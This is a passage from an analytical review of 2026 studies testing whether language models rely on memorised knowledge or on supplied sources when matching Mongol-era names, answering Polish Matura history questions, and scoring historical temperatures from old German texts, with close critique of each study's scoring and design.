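For 160 of the pairs, the researchers wrote a short description to go with each name. A description might cover the person's dates, office, family, home or part in some event. Several rules stop it from giving away the answer:

- It has to come from the source that contains the name, or from another source that the researchers have linked to that name.
- It cannot state that the two names belong to the same person.
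- It cannot include any other name for the person.
- The researchers cannot copy the two descriptions from one general account of the person.
- If the names do belong to the same person, the descriptions need independent sources.

For example, if "Oghul Qaimish" and "Camus" were a pair, one description could say that she governed after the khan's death in 1248, and the other that she sent cloth to the French king. Neither description could say that Camus was another form of Qaimish, because a model could then answer by matching the names.

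The first version of the evidence broke the rule about copying. Chen and Zhang had written descriptions of people and reused them for each person's different names, so the two descriptions in a matching pair could contain the same text, while descriptions of different people did not. A model could have found many matching pairs by looking for repeated wording, without knowing or working out anything about the Mongols.

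The researchers noticed the flaw in the development set before they ran the test. They discarded the descriptions and wrote new ones separately for each name and source. Then they checked the new set for duplicated text, statements of identity, alternative names and simple word patterns. None of the published results use the first version.

The repair did not remove every clue, and perhaps no repair could. One of the comparison programs ignores the names and measures how many words two descriptions share:

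*J* = words in both descriptions / different words in the two descriptions combined

These invented descriptions show how it works:

- (A) widow of Güyük who governed after his death
- (B) wife of Güyük who sent a letter to France
- (C) daughter of an Oirat ruler who married Möngke

A and B share three of 14 words, so *J* is 0.21. A and C share two of 14, so *J* is 0.14. With a cut-off between the two scores, the program would correctly match A with B and separate A from C, but only because A and B both contain "Güyük".

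This program was right on 76.9% of the 108 test pairs with evidence. Gemini Embedding 2, a Google program that compares the meanings of texts, got 86.1%. A model can therefore score well above 50% by noticing that two descriptions are about similar things, so 77% or 86% is a fairer baseline than chance. Some overlap between descriptions is legitimate, because two accounts of the same woman will often mention the same husband.

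### The test and its results

Chen and Zhang tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Terra, Luna and Sol), Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model that they ran themselves. They gave each model the 108 pairs with the names alone, the descriptions alone, both together, and the names with descriptions of other people. For the last condition, they reassigned the descriptions in three ways and scored each separately.

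The models' responses gave a confidence level for each of three answers: "same", "different" and "ambiguous". The researchers took the answer with the highest confidence as the model's choice. Since every pair in the main test has a definite answer, they treated "ambiguous" as an abstention and marked it wrong.

| Model | Names only | Descriptions only | Both | Names with other people's descriptions |
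|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 32.4% | 87.0% | 100% | 13.9–16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.5% | 80.6% | 99.1% | 11.1–22.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.6% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 0.9–4.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.4% | 94.4% | 100% | 49.1–50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 94.4% | 88.0% | 57.4–63.9% |

The commercial models improved by 68 to 94 percentage points when they received the descriptions as well as the names. Qwen improved by only 13 points, from 81 correct answers to 95, just two more than Gemini Embedding 2 got by comparing the descriptions.

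### Abstaining on names alone

Converting the percentages into numbers of pairs suggests that the commercial models knew more about the people than the first column of the results indicates, where they seem to have known almost nothing.

| Model, names only | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35 | 3 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7 | 0 | 101 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 0 | 103 |
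| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 22 | 0 | 86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81 | 27 | 0 |

The commercial models hardly ever gave a wrong answer. With the descriptions added, they got 361 more answers right in total. At least 358 of these replaced abstentions rather than wrong answers.

If Terra had guessed at random instead of abstaining, it would have got about half of its 70 abstentions right and scored about 65% on names alone. The descriptions would then have added 35 points instead of 68. The same calculation raises Sol's score to about 52% and cuts its gain from 94 points to 47. Both gains are still large, but roughly half of each original figure came from counting abstentions as wrong answers.

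The low scores also do not show how much prior knowledge the models had. Given only the names, Luna answered 19 of the 316 test pairs, Sol 13 and Gemini 53, and every answer was correct. The models may have recognised more of the people without being confident enough to answer. As with the passage-free test on SAT questions, a tester has to make the model choose an answer to measure its prior knowledge.

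For a historian, though, the abstentions are good news. On most of the pairs, Terra, Luna, Sol and Gemini declined to identify someone from a name but then identified them correctly from a chronicle, as a good research assistant would.

The five pairs with identical names show the same problem with the scoring. Chen and Zhang report that the five models got 0 out of 25 correct from the names alone. But Luna, Sol and Gemini gave no wrong answers on names alone, so all 15 of their failures were abstentions. Terra gave only three wrong answers in total, so it abstained on at least two of the five pairs. At least 17 of the 25 failures were therefore abstentions, which is a sensible response to two identical names and no other information.

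With the descriptions, the models got 24 of the 25 right, and Sol abstained on the other. Qwen, which never abstained, judged all five pairs to be the same person from the names alone and all five to be different people once it had the descriptions. The names had not changed, so Qwen must have used the descriptions. Five pairs is a very small sample, but this is the clearest evidence in the study that a model based its answer on the text.

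### Recognising someone from a description

All five models did well with the descriptions alone, and Gemini and Qwen got 94.4% right. One possible interpretation is that they had stopped relying on prior knowledge, since they had no names to recognise.

However, a description can identify a famous person as well as a name can. Suppose one text describes a khan's widow who governed the Mongol Empire from 1248 to 1251, and the other describes a Mongol queen who sent cloth to the king of France. Neither text contains the facts in the other. A careful reader who knew nothing else would abstain, but a model that had learned about Oghul Qaimish in training could recognise her in both and correctly answer "same".

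The model's answer would depend on both the descriptions and the prior knowledge that connected them. Chen and Zhang's rules keep a person's alternative names out of the text, but a model could still supply them from prior knowledge.

A tester could check for this by giving the model one description at a time and asking who the person is. If the model can name the person from either description alone, a correct answer on that pair is weak evidence that it compared the texts. Invented people would be a stronger check, as they were with the Zogloxians, but someone would also have to invent enough of an empire's history to give them plausible relatives and dates.

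A tester could also change a detail, for example by moving the widow's regency to the 1290s in her description and leaving the account of the French embassy in the 1250s. A model that relied on the texts should then be less likely to answer "same", because the dates no longer fit comfortably within one lifetime, but one that had recognised Oghul Qaimish might still give that answer. Deleting a detail, as in the tests on puzzles and harbour records, would show whether the answer depended on it.

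### Descriptions of the wrong people

Scores fell sharply when the names came with other people's descriptions. Terra, for example, dropped from 100% to between 13.9% and 16.7%. This shows that the models' high scores did not come simply from more text about the Mongols in the prompt.

The prompt told the models that the descriptions belonged to other people, so the result does not show that they can detect mismatched evidence. Terra, Luna and Sol responded by abstaining on 78% to 96% of the pairs, depending on the model and the reassignment. This was reasonable, but the scoring counted it as failure. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that the comparison cannot separate the effect of the wrong evidence from the effect of the warning.

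Gemini scored 20.4% with the names alone but about 50% when it was also given the wrong descriptions. It abstained on about 80% of the pairs in the first case and on no more than 6.5% in the second. Gemini may have compared the descriptions despite the warning. Nearly any two mismatched descriptions would seem to be about different people, and a model that always answered "different" would get exactly half the pairs right. The published figures are consistent with this explanation but don't include the breakdown of answers needed to confirm it.

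Qwen's score fell from 75.0% with the names alone to between 57.4% and 63.9% with the wrong descriptions. The descriptions apparently influenced its answers even though the prompt stated that they were about other people.

A better test would reassign the descriptions without telling the models, as Chen and Zhang suggest for future work. If a model already knew that two names belonged to the same ruler, describing one as a general and the other as a princess would contradict that knowledge, much as a conflict passage does.

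The researchers had a similar difficulty with ten further pairs that scholars have not firmly resolved. All five models answered "ambiguous" every time, but the researchers had told them in the prompt that the question was unresolved and that they did not have to choose. The result is mainly useful as evidence about Qwen, which answered "ambiguous" for all ten of these pairs and for none of the others. This shows that it could give that answer but probably needed a hint.

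### When names made Qwen worse

Qwen got 102 of the 108 pairs right from the descriptions alone but only 95 when it also had the names. Adding the names corrected three wrong answers and made ten right answers wrong. If names made no difference, each of those 13 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 9% of the time. The drop could therefore be due to chance, and Chen and Zhang do not claim otherwise.

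The errors do have something in common. With both names and descriptions, Qwen made 13 mistakes, and in every one it merged two different people. Three were mistakes that it had also made without the names. The researchers read the explanations that Qwen gave with its answers and sorted the other ten:

- In five, Qwen claimed without evidence that one name was an alias of the other or a different way of writing it.
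- In four, the explanation recognised conflicts between the two people, such as different dates, offices or families, but the answer was still "same".
- In one, Qwen confused two people with broadly similar roles or dates.

The four contradictory answers are another reason not to treat a model's explanation as a record of how it reached its answer. A historian who read only the explanation might have thought Qwen had separated the two people.

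Chen and Zhang call the ten cases "surface-form interference", meaning that the names disrupted a judgment that Qwen could make correctly without them. The mistakes must have involved names that looked less similar than the closest matches, because when Qwen had the descriptions, it correctly separated all the pairs with identical names and all seven pairs that the researchers had classed as nearly identical. This counts against the obvious explanation, that two names looked alike and Qwen could not ignore the resemblance.

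The other published scores are further evidence against blaming the names alone. Qwen had judged nine of the 13 pairs correctly from the names alone and ten from the descriptions alone, so it must have judged at least six correctly both ways (9 + 10 − 13 = 6). For those pairs, it correctly answered "different" when it had only the names or only the descriptions, but answered "same" when it had both. Perhaps having both gave it more material for inventing a connection, which would fit the unsupported claims about aliases. This is a guess, since the study covers only one small model and a handful of errors.

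### Famous and obscure people

If the models answered from memory, they should have done better on famous people. To test this, Chen and Zhang sorted the 84 people by prominence before running the models, with 14 in the top group, 41 in the middle and 29 in the bottom.

They then calculated how closely each model's accuracy followed prominence across the 158 matching pairs in the full test, using the names alone. They used a rank correlation, where 1 would mean that accuracy always rose with prominence and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

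| Model | Correlation with prominence |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.07 |

Only Luna's correlation remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing five models. That correlation is hard to interpret because Luna answered only 19 of the 316 test pairs. It may reflect which people Luna gave an identification for more than its prior knowledge of them.

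Terra's and Sol's weak correlations also do not show that the models lacked knowledge of famous people. Sol abstained on nearly everything, so its accuracy could hardly vary. The groups are only a rough guide to how often a person appears in training data.

When given both names and descriptions, all five models got every matching pair right, whether the person was famous or obscure. This is encouraging for historians, who spend much of their time on minor officials and relatives whom no model is likely to have learned much about. But because the models made no mistakes on these pairs, the result cannot show whether recognising the famous people made their pairs easier.

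### From short descriptions to real sources

Chen and Zhang gave the models short paraphrases instead of the chronicles themselves. They had already found the relevant passages, understood them and picked out the details that help to identify someone. A historian has to do this work before comparing anything.

Paraphrasing can also make the descriptions easier to match. In Möngke's letter, the regent's husband is "Gukuk Khan". If a paraphrase changed this to "Güyük", the spelling used in modern histories, a model could connect the two descriptions through his name without working out that Gukuk and Güyük were the same man. The rules cover only the names of the person in question, and Chen and Zhang don't say whether they standardised the names of relatives.

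Other researchers could not check this when the paper came out in August 2026, because the authors had not yet released the pairs, the descriptions or the exact prompts, though they planned to. The correct answers also come from the authors' own register. They reviewed all 84 people against the scholarly evidence but did not have several historians label the pairs independently. A few disputed identifications would barely change an improvement of 68 points, but they could substantially change Qwen's count of 13 errors.

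Of the full test's 158 matching pairs, the researchers kept all 54 that met their rules for evidence. For the other 104, they did not have suitable independent evidence for both names. The near-perfect scores therefore apply only to the best-documented people, whose records are good enough to identify them. A careful historian might also have to abstain on many of the others.

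## Historical sources whose date matters: a Polish exam and old weather reports

The models in the Mongol study received dates that the researchers had picked out of the chronicles. Many real sources have no date, or were written long after the events they describe, so a reader has to combine their contents with knowledge of the period. Two studies from 2026 suggest that models can use too little of this knowledge or too much. On a Polish school exam, several models failed to use famous dates that they almost certainly knew. When other models estimated past temperatures from old German texts, they may have relied on knowledge of the modern climate over what they read, though the evidence for this is weaker.

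### Near-perfect scores on the *Matura*

Polish students take the *Matura*, an exam set by the Central Examination Board (CKE), at the end of secondary school. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the history papers from 2023, 2024 and 2025, which contain 112 short questions and nine essay topics. Every short question comes with a source, such as an extract from a chronicle, a map or a family tree. Some of these questions are multiple-choice or true-or-false, but many ask for a short written answer. The researchers sent each question to each model three times and marked the replies using the official scheme, and an experienced examiner checked the marks.

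Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while students averaged 44.1%. Even GPT-4o, the weakest of the eight models, scored between 84% and 89% on each exam paper, which would put it at or above the 94th percentile of students.

These scores do not show how much the models used the sources. The instructions in CKE's *Egzamin maturalny Formuła 2023 Historia* (2025), the exam paper, require students to answer only from the sources unless a question says otherwise. But CKE's *Sprawozdanie za rok 2025* (2025), the official report on the results, describes the tasks as requiring both the sources and the students' own knowledge. The essay, worth 15 of the 60 marks, has no source. Trzoss's group never removed the sources from the other questions, so nobody knows how many the models could have answered without them.

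They also could not rule out contamination, because CKE publishes its papers and marking schemes online. They argue that memorised answers would not explain the results well, since the models did worst on questions about Poland's communist period that depend on specifically Polish knowledge. This is weak evidence, because a model could have memorised some answers and not others.

The models' release dates are more informative. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so their training data almost certainly did not include the paper that students sat in May 2025. GPT-4o scored 85.4% on that paper and Claude scored 86.1%. On the earlier papers, GPT-4o scored about the same as it did in 2025, and Claude scored about 4 percentage points higher than it did in 2025. Exam papers in the training data therefore probably contributed little to these two models' scores. Prior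 knowledge of history may have contributed a great deal, because the textbooks and documents that the exam draws on were online long before 2025.

On the short questions, nearly every model did better on world history than on Polish history. The gap was negligible for the two leading models but ranged from 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points for the other six. Grok 4, for example, got 97.6% on world history and 91.7% on Polish history. If models used memory to fill in what the sources left out, one would expect most to do worse on Polish history, because they have probably learned less about it. But the Polish questions may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

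### Which constitution came first?

One question in the 2025 paper shows how a source and prior knowledge can depend on each other. It has three short extracts from documents, with no names or dates. Students match each extract to a country, then decide which document is the oldest and justify the answer "by referring to the sources and your own knowledge".

| Extract | What it describes | Document | Year |
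|---|---|---|---|
| A | A Congress with a Senate and a House of Representatives, whose members face election every two years | United States Constitution | 1787 |
| B | A five-member Directory with executive power | French constitution of the Directory period | 1795 |
| C | A king whose person is sacred, and a royal council that includes the primate, the head of the clergy | Polish Constitution of 3 May | 1791 |

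Answering the question requires the extracts, to identify the documents, and prior knowledge, to date them. A careful reader who knew nothing about the period could not answer, because nothing in the extracts puts them in order. A model that had learned all three dates but had not seen the extracts would have no basis for choosing a letter.

CKE's *Zasady oceniania rozwiązań zadań* (2025), the marking scheme, gives the single mark only for the right choice, justified with reference to the sources. One of its two sample answers gives the date of each document. The other identifies the American constitution from the word "Congress", states that it was the first constitution in the world, and concludes that the other two must be later. A student could therefore get the mark by recognising one extract and remembering one fact from class.

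Students earned only 27% of the available marks on this question. According to CKE, those who chose wrongly most often picked the Polish constitution.

The models earned 10 of 24 possible marks, or 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 were right all three times, and GPT-5.4 was right once. The other four always failed, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest score on the whole exam. Trzoss and colleagues found that the models recognised the documents but put them in the wrong order.

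This mistake is strange because the dates of the American and Polish constitutions are very well known, and a model that can identify both documents can almost certainly date them too. Most likely, the models had learned the dates but did not use them. However, the paper does not quote the failed answers, so readers cannot check which extract each model chose.

A tester could follow up by naming the three constitutions, without the extracts, and asking which is the oldest. If a model answered correctly, it would have the knowledge it failed to use in the exam. The tester could then show it one extract at a time and ask for the date. A model that got all three dates right but still chose the wrong document would have failed only at comparing them.

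### Source decontextualization

Trzoss and colleagues think several of the models' failures have a common cause, which they call source decontextualization. It occurs when a model reasons from what a source describes without considering who produced the source and when. In Wineburg's terms, the model neglects sourcing and contextualization.

Suppose a tester supplies a soldier's memoir of Napoleon's 1812 invasion of Russia, written in 1850, and a newspaper report on a bridge that opened in 1830. A model making this error would choose the memoir as the older text because 1812 came before 1830. A historian would notice that the soldier wrote it as an old man, so the newspaper report is older.

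The researchers' main example does not fit this description well. It comes from CKE's *Egzamin maturalny Formuła 2023 Historia* (2024), the previous year's paper, and uses two passages from a medieval Polish chronicle. In passage A, the German king Henry V demands that Poland's ruler take back his brother and pay tribute, and the ruler refuses. In passage B, the chronicler comments on the expulsion of a Polish king who had ordered the mutilation of a bishop. The question is which passage describes later events.

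The answer is A, because Henry V invaded Poland in 1109 and the king in passage B, Bolesław the Bold, had lost his throne in 1079. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were right every time, and the other six models were always wrong.

Trzoss's group explains that the models compared the contents of the passages when they should have considered the context in which the author wrote them. But both passages come from the same chronicle by the same author, so knowing when he wrote it would not help to order them. The question is also about the date of the events, not the date of writing, and students have to refer to information in both passages, which means comparing their contents.

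The six models probably failed to identify the people. A reader who didn't recognise them might take the two passages as one story, in which a ruler defies a foreign king and later loses his throne, and so put B last. The page reference could lead to the same mistake if the models received it. It lists pages 54 and 132, suggesting that A came from the earlier page, but the chronicle covers Bolesław the Bold's expulsion well before Henry V's invasion.

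The wording may also have contributed. The question about the constitutions asks for the student's own knowledge, but the one about the chronicle mentions only the passages. A model that therefore used only the passages could not have dated the events. Wording cannot be the whole explanation, though, because most of the models also failed the question about the constitutions.

That question is closer to the error Trzoss's group describes, because it asks when the documents were written. But a constitution describes a system of government and mentions few events that could mislead a reader. A model could still judge by the contents, perhaps by assuming that a document with a king must be older than one with a congress. It would then choose the Polish constitution, the most common wrong answer among students.

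In both cases the models seem to have used too little prior knowledge to interpret the source. This is the opposite of the error of answering "1,500" when asked what the Baltimore newspaper reported. The evidence that source decontextualization is a distinct error is weaker, because the clearest example is about something else.

The researchers describe another error, temporal disorientation, in which a model identifies the right people or ideas but puts them in the wrong period or order. One example is a 2025 question about a Polish military force established by treaty during the Second World War. Students must decide whether a second source describes what later happened to that force.

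The next table compares models and students on the three questions that were hardest for the models. The students' results for 2024 come from Kowalczyk, Palkij and Suski (2024), in *Sprawozdanie za rok 2024*.

| Question | Marks earned by models | Marks earned by students |
|---|---|---|
| Which chronicle passage describes later events? (2024) | 25% | 22% |
| Which constitution came first? (2025) | 42% | 27% |
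| Does the second source describe the same military force? (2025) | 42% | 26% |
| Whole paper, 2024 | 93% | 42% |
| Whole paper, 2025 | 89% | 45% |

The models' large advantage over students almost disappeared on the chronicle question. Trzoss and colleagues emphasise that different questions were hard for models and for students, but their list of the hardest questions for students includes none from 2025. In that year's exam, the question about the military force was the hardest for students, and the one about the constitutions tied for second. So part of the difficulty probably comes from the questions themselves.

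### Estimating temperatures from old weather reports

Climate historians use written records to estimate temperatures from before people had thermometers. They read descriptions of a month in chronicles, diaries and newspapers, such as reports of ice on a river or an early harvest, and score the month from −3 to +3. Zero means normal for that place, and negative scores mean colder than normal. They calibrate this scale, which the historian Christian Pfister introduced, using years that have both written descriptions and thermometer readings.

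In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested whether language models could produce these scores. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 702 quotations from between 1500 and 2000, mostly in German, and asked them to score each one from −3 to +3. The 300 quotations from before 1900 included 60 from each of five periods and were evenly divided among cold, average and warm months. The other 402 came from an earlier part of the study and were not balanced in this way.

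The researchers then subtracted the experts' score from the model's. If the experts gave a month −2 and the model gave it −0.5, the model's score was 1.5 points too warm. The table shows the average difference for each period.

| Period | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek v4 | Claude | Qwen3.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1599 | −0.33 | −0.53 | −0.48 | −0.68 | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| 1600–1699 | −0.28 | −0.78 | −0.77 | −0.70 | −0.31 | −0.48 |
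| 1700–1799 | −0.27 | −0.33 | −0.38 | −0.48 | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| 1800–1849 | +0.46 | +0.30 | +0.35 | −0.02 | +0.38 | +0.38 |
| 1850–1899 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.26 | −0.01 | +0.33 | +0.20 |
| 1900–1949 | +1.01 | +0.59 | +0.59 | +0.20 | +0.64 | +0.66 |
| 1950–2000 | +0.81 | +0.21 | +0.11 | −0.52 | +0.28 | +0.29 |

All six models underestimated historical warmth on average before 1800, despite the paper's subtitle, "LLMs Overestimate Historical Warmth". The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's errors, and all six lines rose over time, from 0.13 points per century for Claude to 0.34 for Gemini. Over four centuries, that comes to about half a point for Claude and 1.4 points for Gemini.

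This would matter to anyone who used a model to compare the climate of different centuries, because it would add a false warming trend to the real one. But the year of the quotation explained only about 1% to 5% of the variation in the models' errors. The errors were also large. On quotations from the 20th century, Gemini was wrong by an average of 1.7 points, while a simple program that learned which words go with cold or warm months was wrong by only 0.9 on a slightly larger set.

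### Did the models assume that the world had warmed?

Creanga and Dinu suggest that what the models had learned about the modern climate overrode the quotations. On this view, a model has learned that recent months tend to be warm, so it gives higher estimates for them whatever the text describes.

They also considered whether the models were reading the date in a quotation and sensibly taking the climate of that period into account. To test this, they replaced every four-digit year with a placeholder, deleted phrases such as "Anno Domini", and gave the edited quotations to four of the models. The results hardly changed. Gemini's trend rose from 0.34 to 0.35 points per century and DeepSeek's from 0.25 to 0.30, while the other two fell very slightly. The researchers concluded that the models were probably applying a present-day assumption rather than working out the period from the text.

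The result shows that the models did not need explicit dates to produce the trend, but it does not support the rest of the conclusion. If a model applied the same assumption to every quotation, its estimates would be too warm by roughly the same amount in every century. For the error to grow over time, the model has to respond to something that also changes. That could be the spelling, since a text with *schney* for *Schnee* (snow) is obviously old. It could also be the format of 19th- and 20th-century statistical reports or a two-digit year, both of which the researchers acknowledge leaving in.

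The pattern in the table doesn't look much like an assumption about global warming either. The biggest change in the balanced part of the sample was a rise of 0.4 to 0.7 points in every model's average between the 18th century and the early 19th, when industrial warming had barely begun. A model that assumed warming should have been furthest off in the late 20th century, but all six averages fell then. That fall is hard to interpret because the later quotations were not balanced and the months may really have been warmer, leaving less room to overestimate them.

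Creanga and Dinu treat the agreement among six models from different companies as evidence of a shared cause. But the models all rated the same 702 quotations, so the quotations themselves could be the cause. Each period before 1900 had only 60 quotations. If ten of those misled every model into rating them 3 points too warm, the period's average would rise by half a point.

Some of the quotations were probably misleading, because the experts' score describes a whole month and a quotation may record only one event. One newspaper report describes a flood in July 1983, a very hot month with a score of +3. Gemini scored the month at about −1. A flood suggests rain and cool weather, so this may have been a reasonable reading of a report that left out the heat. The study counts Gemini's score as a mistake because it measures factual accuracy, not faithfulness to the quotation.

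Other errors are harder to excuse. Gemini also gave about −1 to a report of a heatwave in July 1997, and +2.5 to a report of an ice jam in January 1942, one of the coldest months on the scale. Only the January 1942 error is in the direction that an assumption of warming would produce.

The models may also have had trouble with the scale. When the researchers showed Gemini three similar quotations with the experts' scores, its average error fell from 1.7 to 1.4 points. The two tests used slightly different sets of quotations, but the improvement suggests that some of the error came from a lack of information about how experts turn words into numbers. Creanga and Dinu add that the meaning of phrases such as "a severe frost" may have changed since 1550, and that older texts are harder to read.

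Two of the tests from earlier sections would separate these explanations better than deleting dates. The tester could remove the quotation and ask the model for a score based only on a month and a year. Any warming in the scores from century to century would directly measure the model's assumption. The tester could also put different dates on the same quotation. If a model rated a report of a mild February higher when it was dated 1980 than 1580, the text could not explain the difference.

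The study is good evidence that models' estimates drift over the centuries, but until someone runs tests like these, it is only suggestive evidence that prior knowledge causes the drift.

### Do scores collapse on harder history tests?

The historian Daniel Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, is more pessimistic about what models can do with history. He compared five benchmarks and found that scores fell sharply when designers removed contaminated material, when the subject moved from Western to global history, and when open-ended questions replaced multiple-choice ones. He concluded that models are good at recognising patterns but cannot yet reason historically.

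Hutchinson's argument helps explain why a high score on multiple-choice history questions like MMLU's is a poor guide to how a model would handle an unfamiliar document. But he submitted the article in November 2025, so his evidence comes from models available by then. It doesn't cover Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in 2026, or the stronger models released since.

The Polish results count against part of his conclusion. Many of the exam's questions require a written answer, and the best models still scored about 96%. The weaker models scored up to 10.8 points lower on Polish history than on world history, while the two leading models dropped very little. These drops fall short of a collapse, but Poland is still a European country with a large written record, so the exam cannot show how the models would do on the history of precolonial Africa, for example.

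Gemini 3.1 Pro also answered both the chronicle question and the constitution question correctly in all three attempts. Hutchinson's conclusion would lead us to expect a model to fail questions like these, which require a reader to recognise an unnamed source or person and work out an order. Although these are only two questions, and both concern famous events, they show that some of the failures Trzoss's group found were limits of particular models and not of language models in general.

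The essays are weaker evidence against Hutchinson, even though they are the most open-ended part of the exam. Seven of the eight models scored close to the maximum of 15 on nearly every topic. Trzoss and colleagues checked the topics where they thought a good historian would reject or qualify the statement in the title, such as the claim that wars with Turkey were the main cause of Poland's decline in the 17th century. GPT-5.4 simply agreed with the statement in two-thirds of its essays on these topics. Essays that the researchers judged to be on the wrong side averaged 14.68, and those they judged to be on the right side averaged 14.69.

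The researchers conclude that the marking rewards fluent writing more than historical thinking. They may be right, but CKE explicitly lets students take any position and gives marks for how well they support it. By that standard, an essay blaming the Turkish wars was not wrong, and the marking scheme worked as CKE intended. The scores show that models can write a well-supported school essay from memory, but not whether they would revise their argument if a source contradicted it.

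The exam provides even less evidence about contamination. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on an exam paper newer than the models, which suggests that models do not need to have seen the questions, but the paper still used well-known documents. Hutchinson's comparison has a different weakness. Separate benchmarks usually differ in subject, difficulty and marking as well as in contamination or format, so a lower score on one of them could have several causes.

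Smith, Breakstone and Wineburg gave students the same questions in two formats. Doing this with models would isolate the effect of open-ended answers. The constitution question nearly does this, since it asks for a choice of three letters and then a justification. If the examiners had marked the two parts separately, the results would show whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong document or chose the right one and explained it badly.
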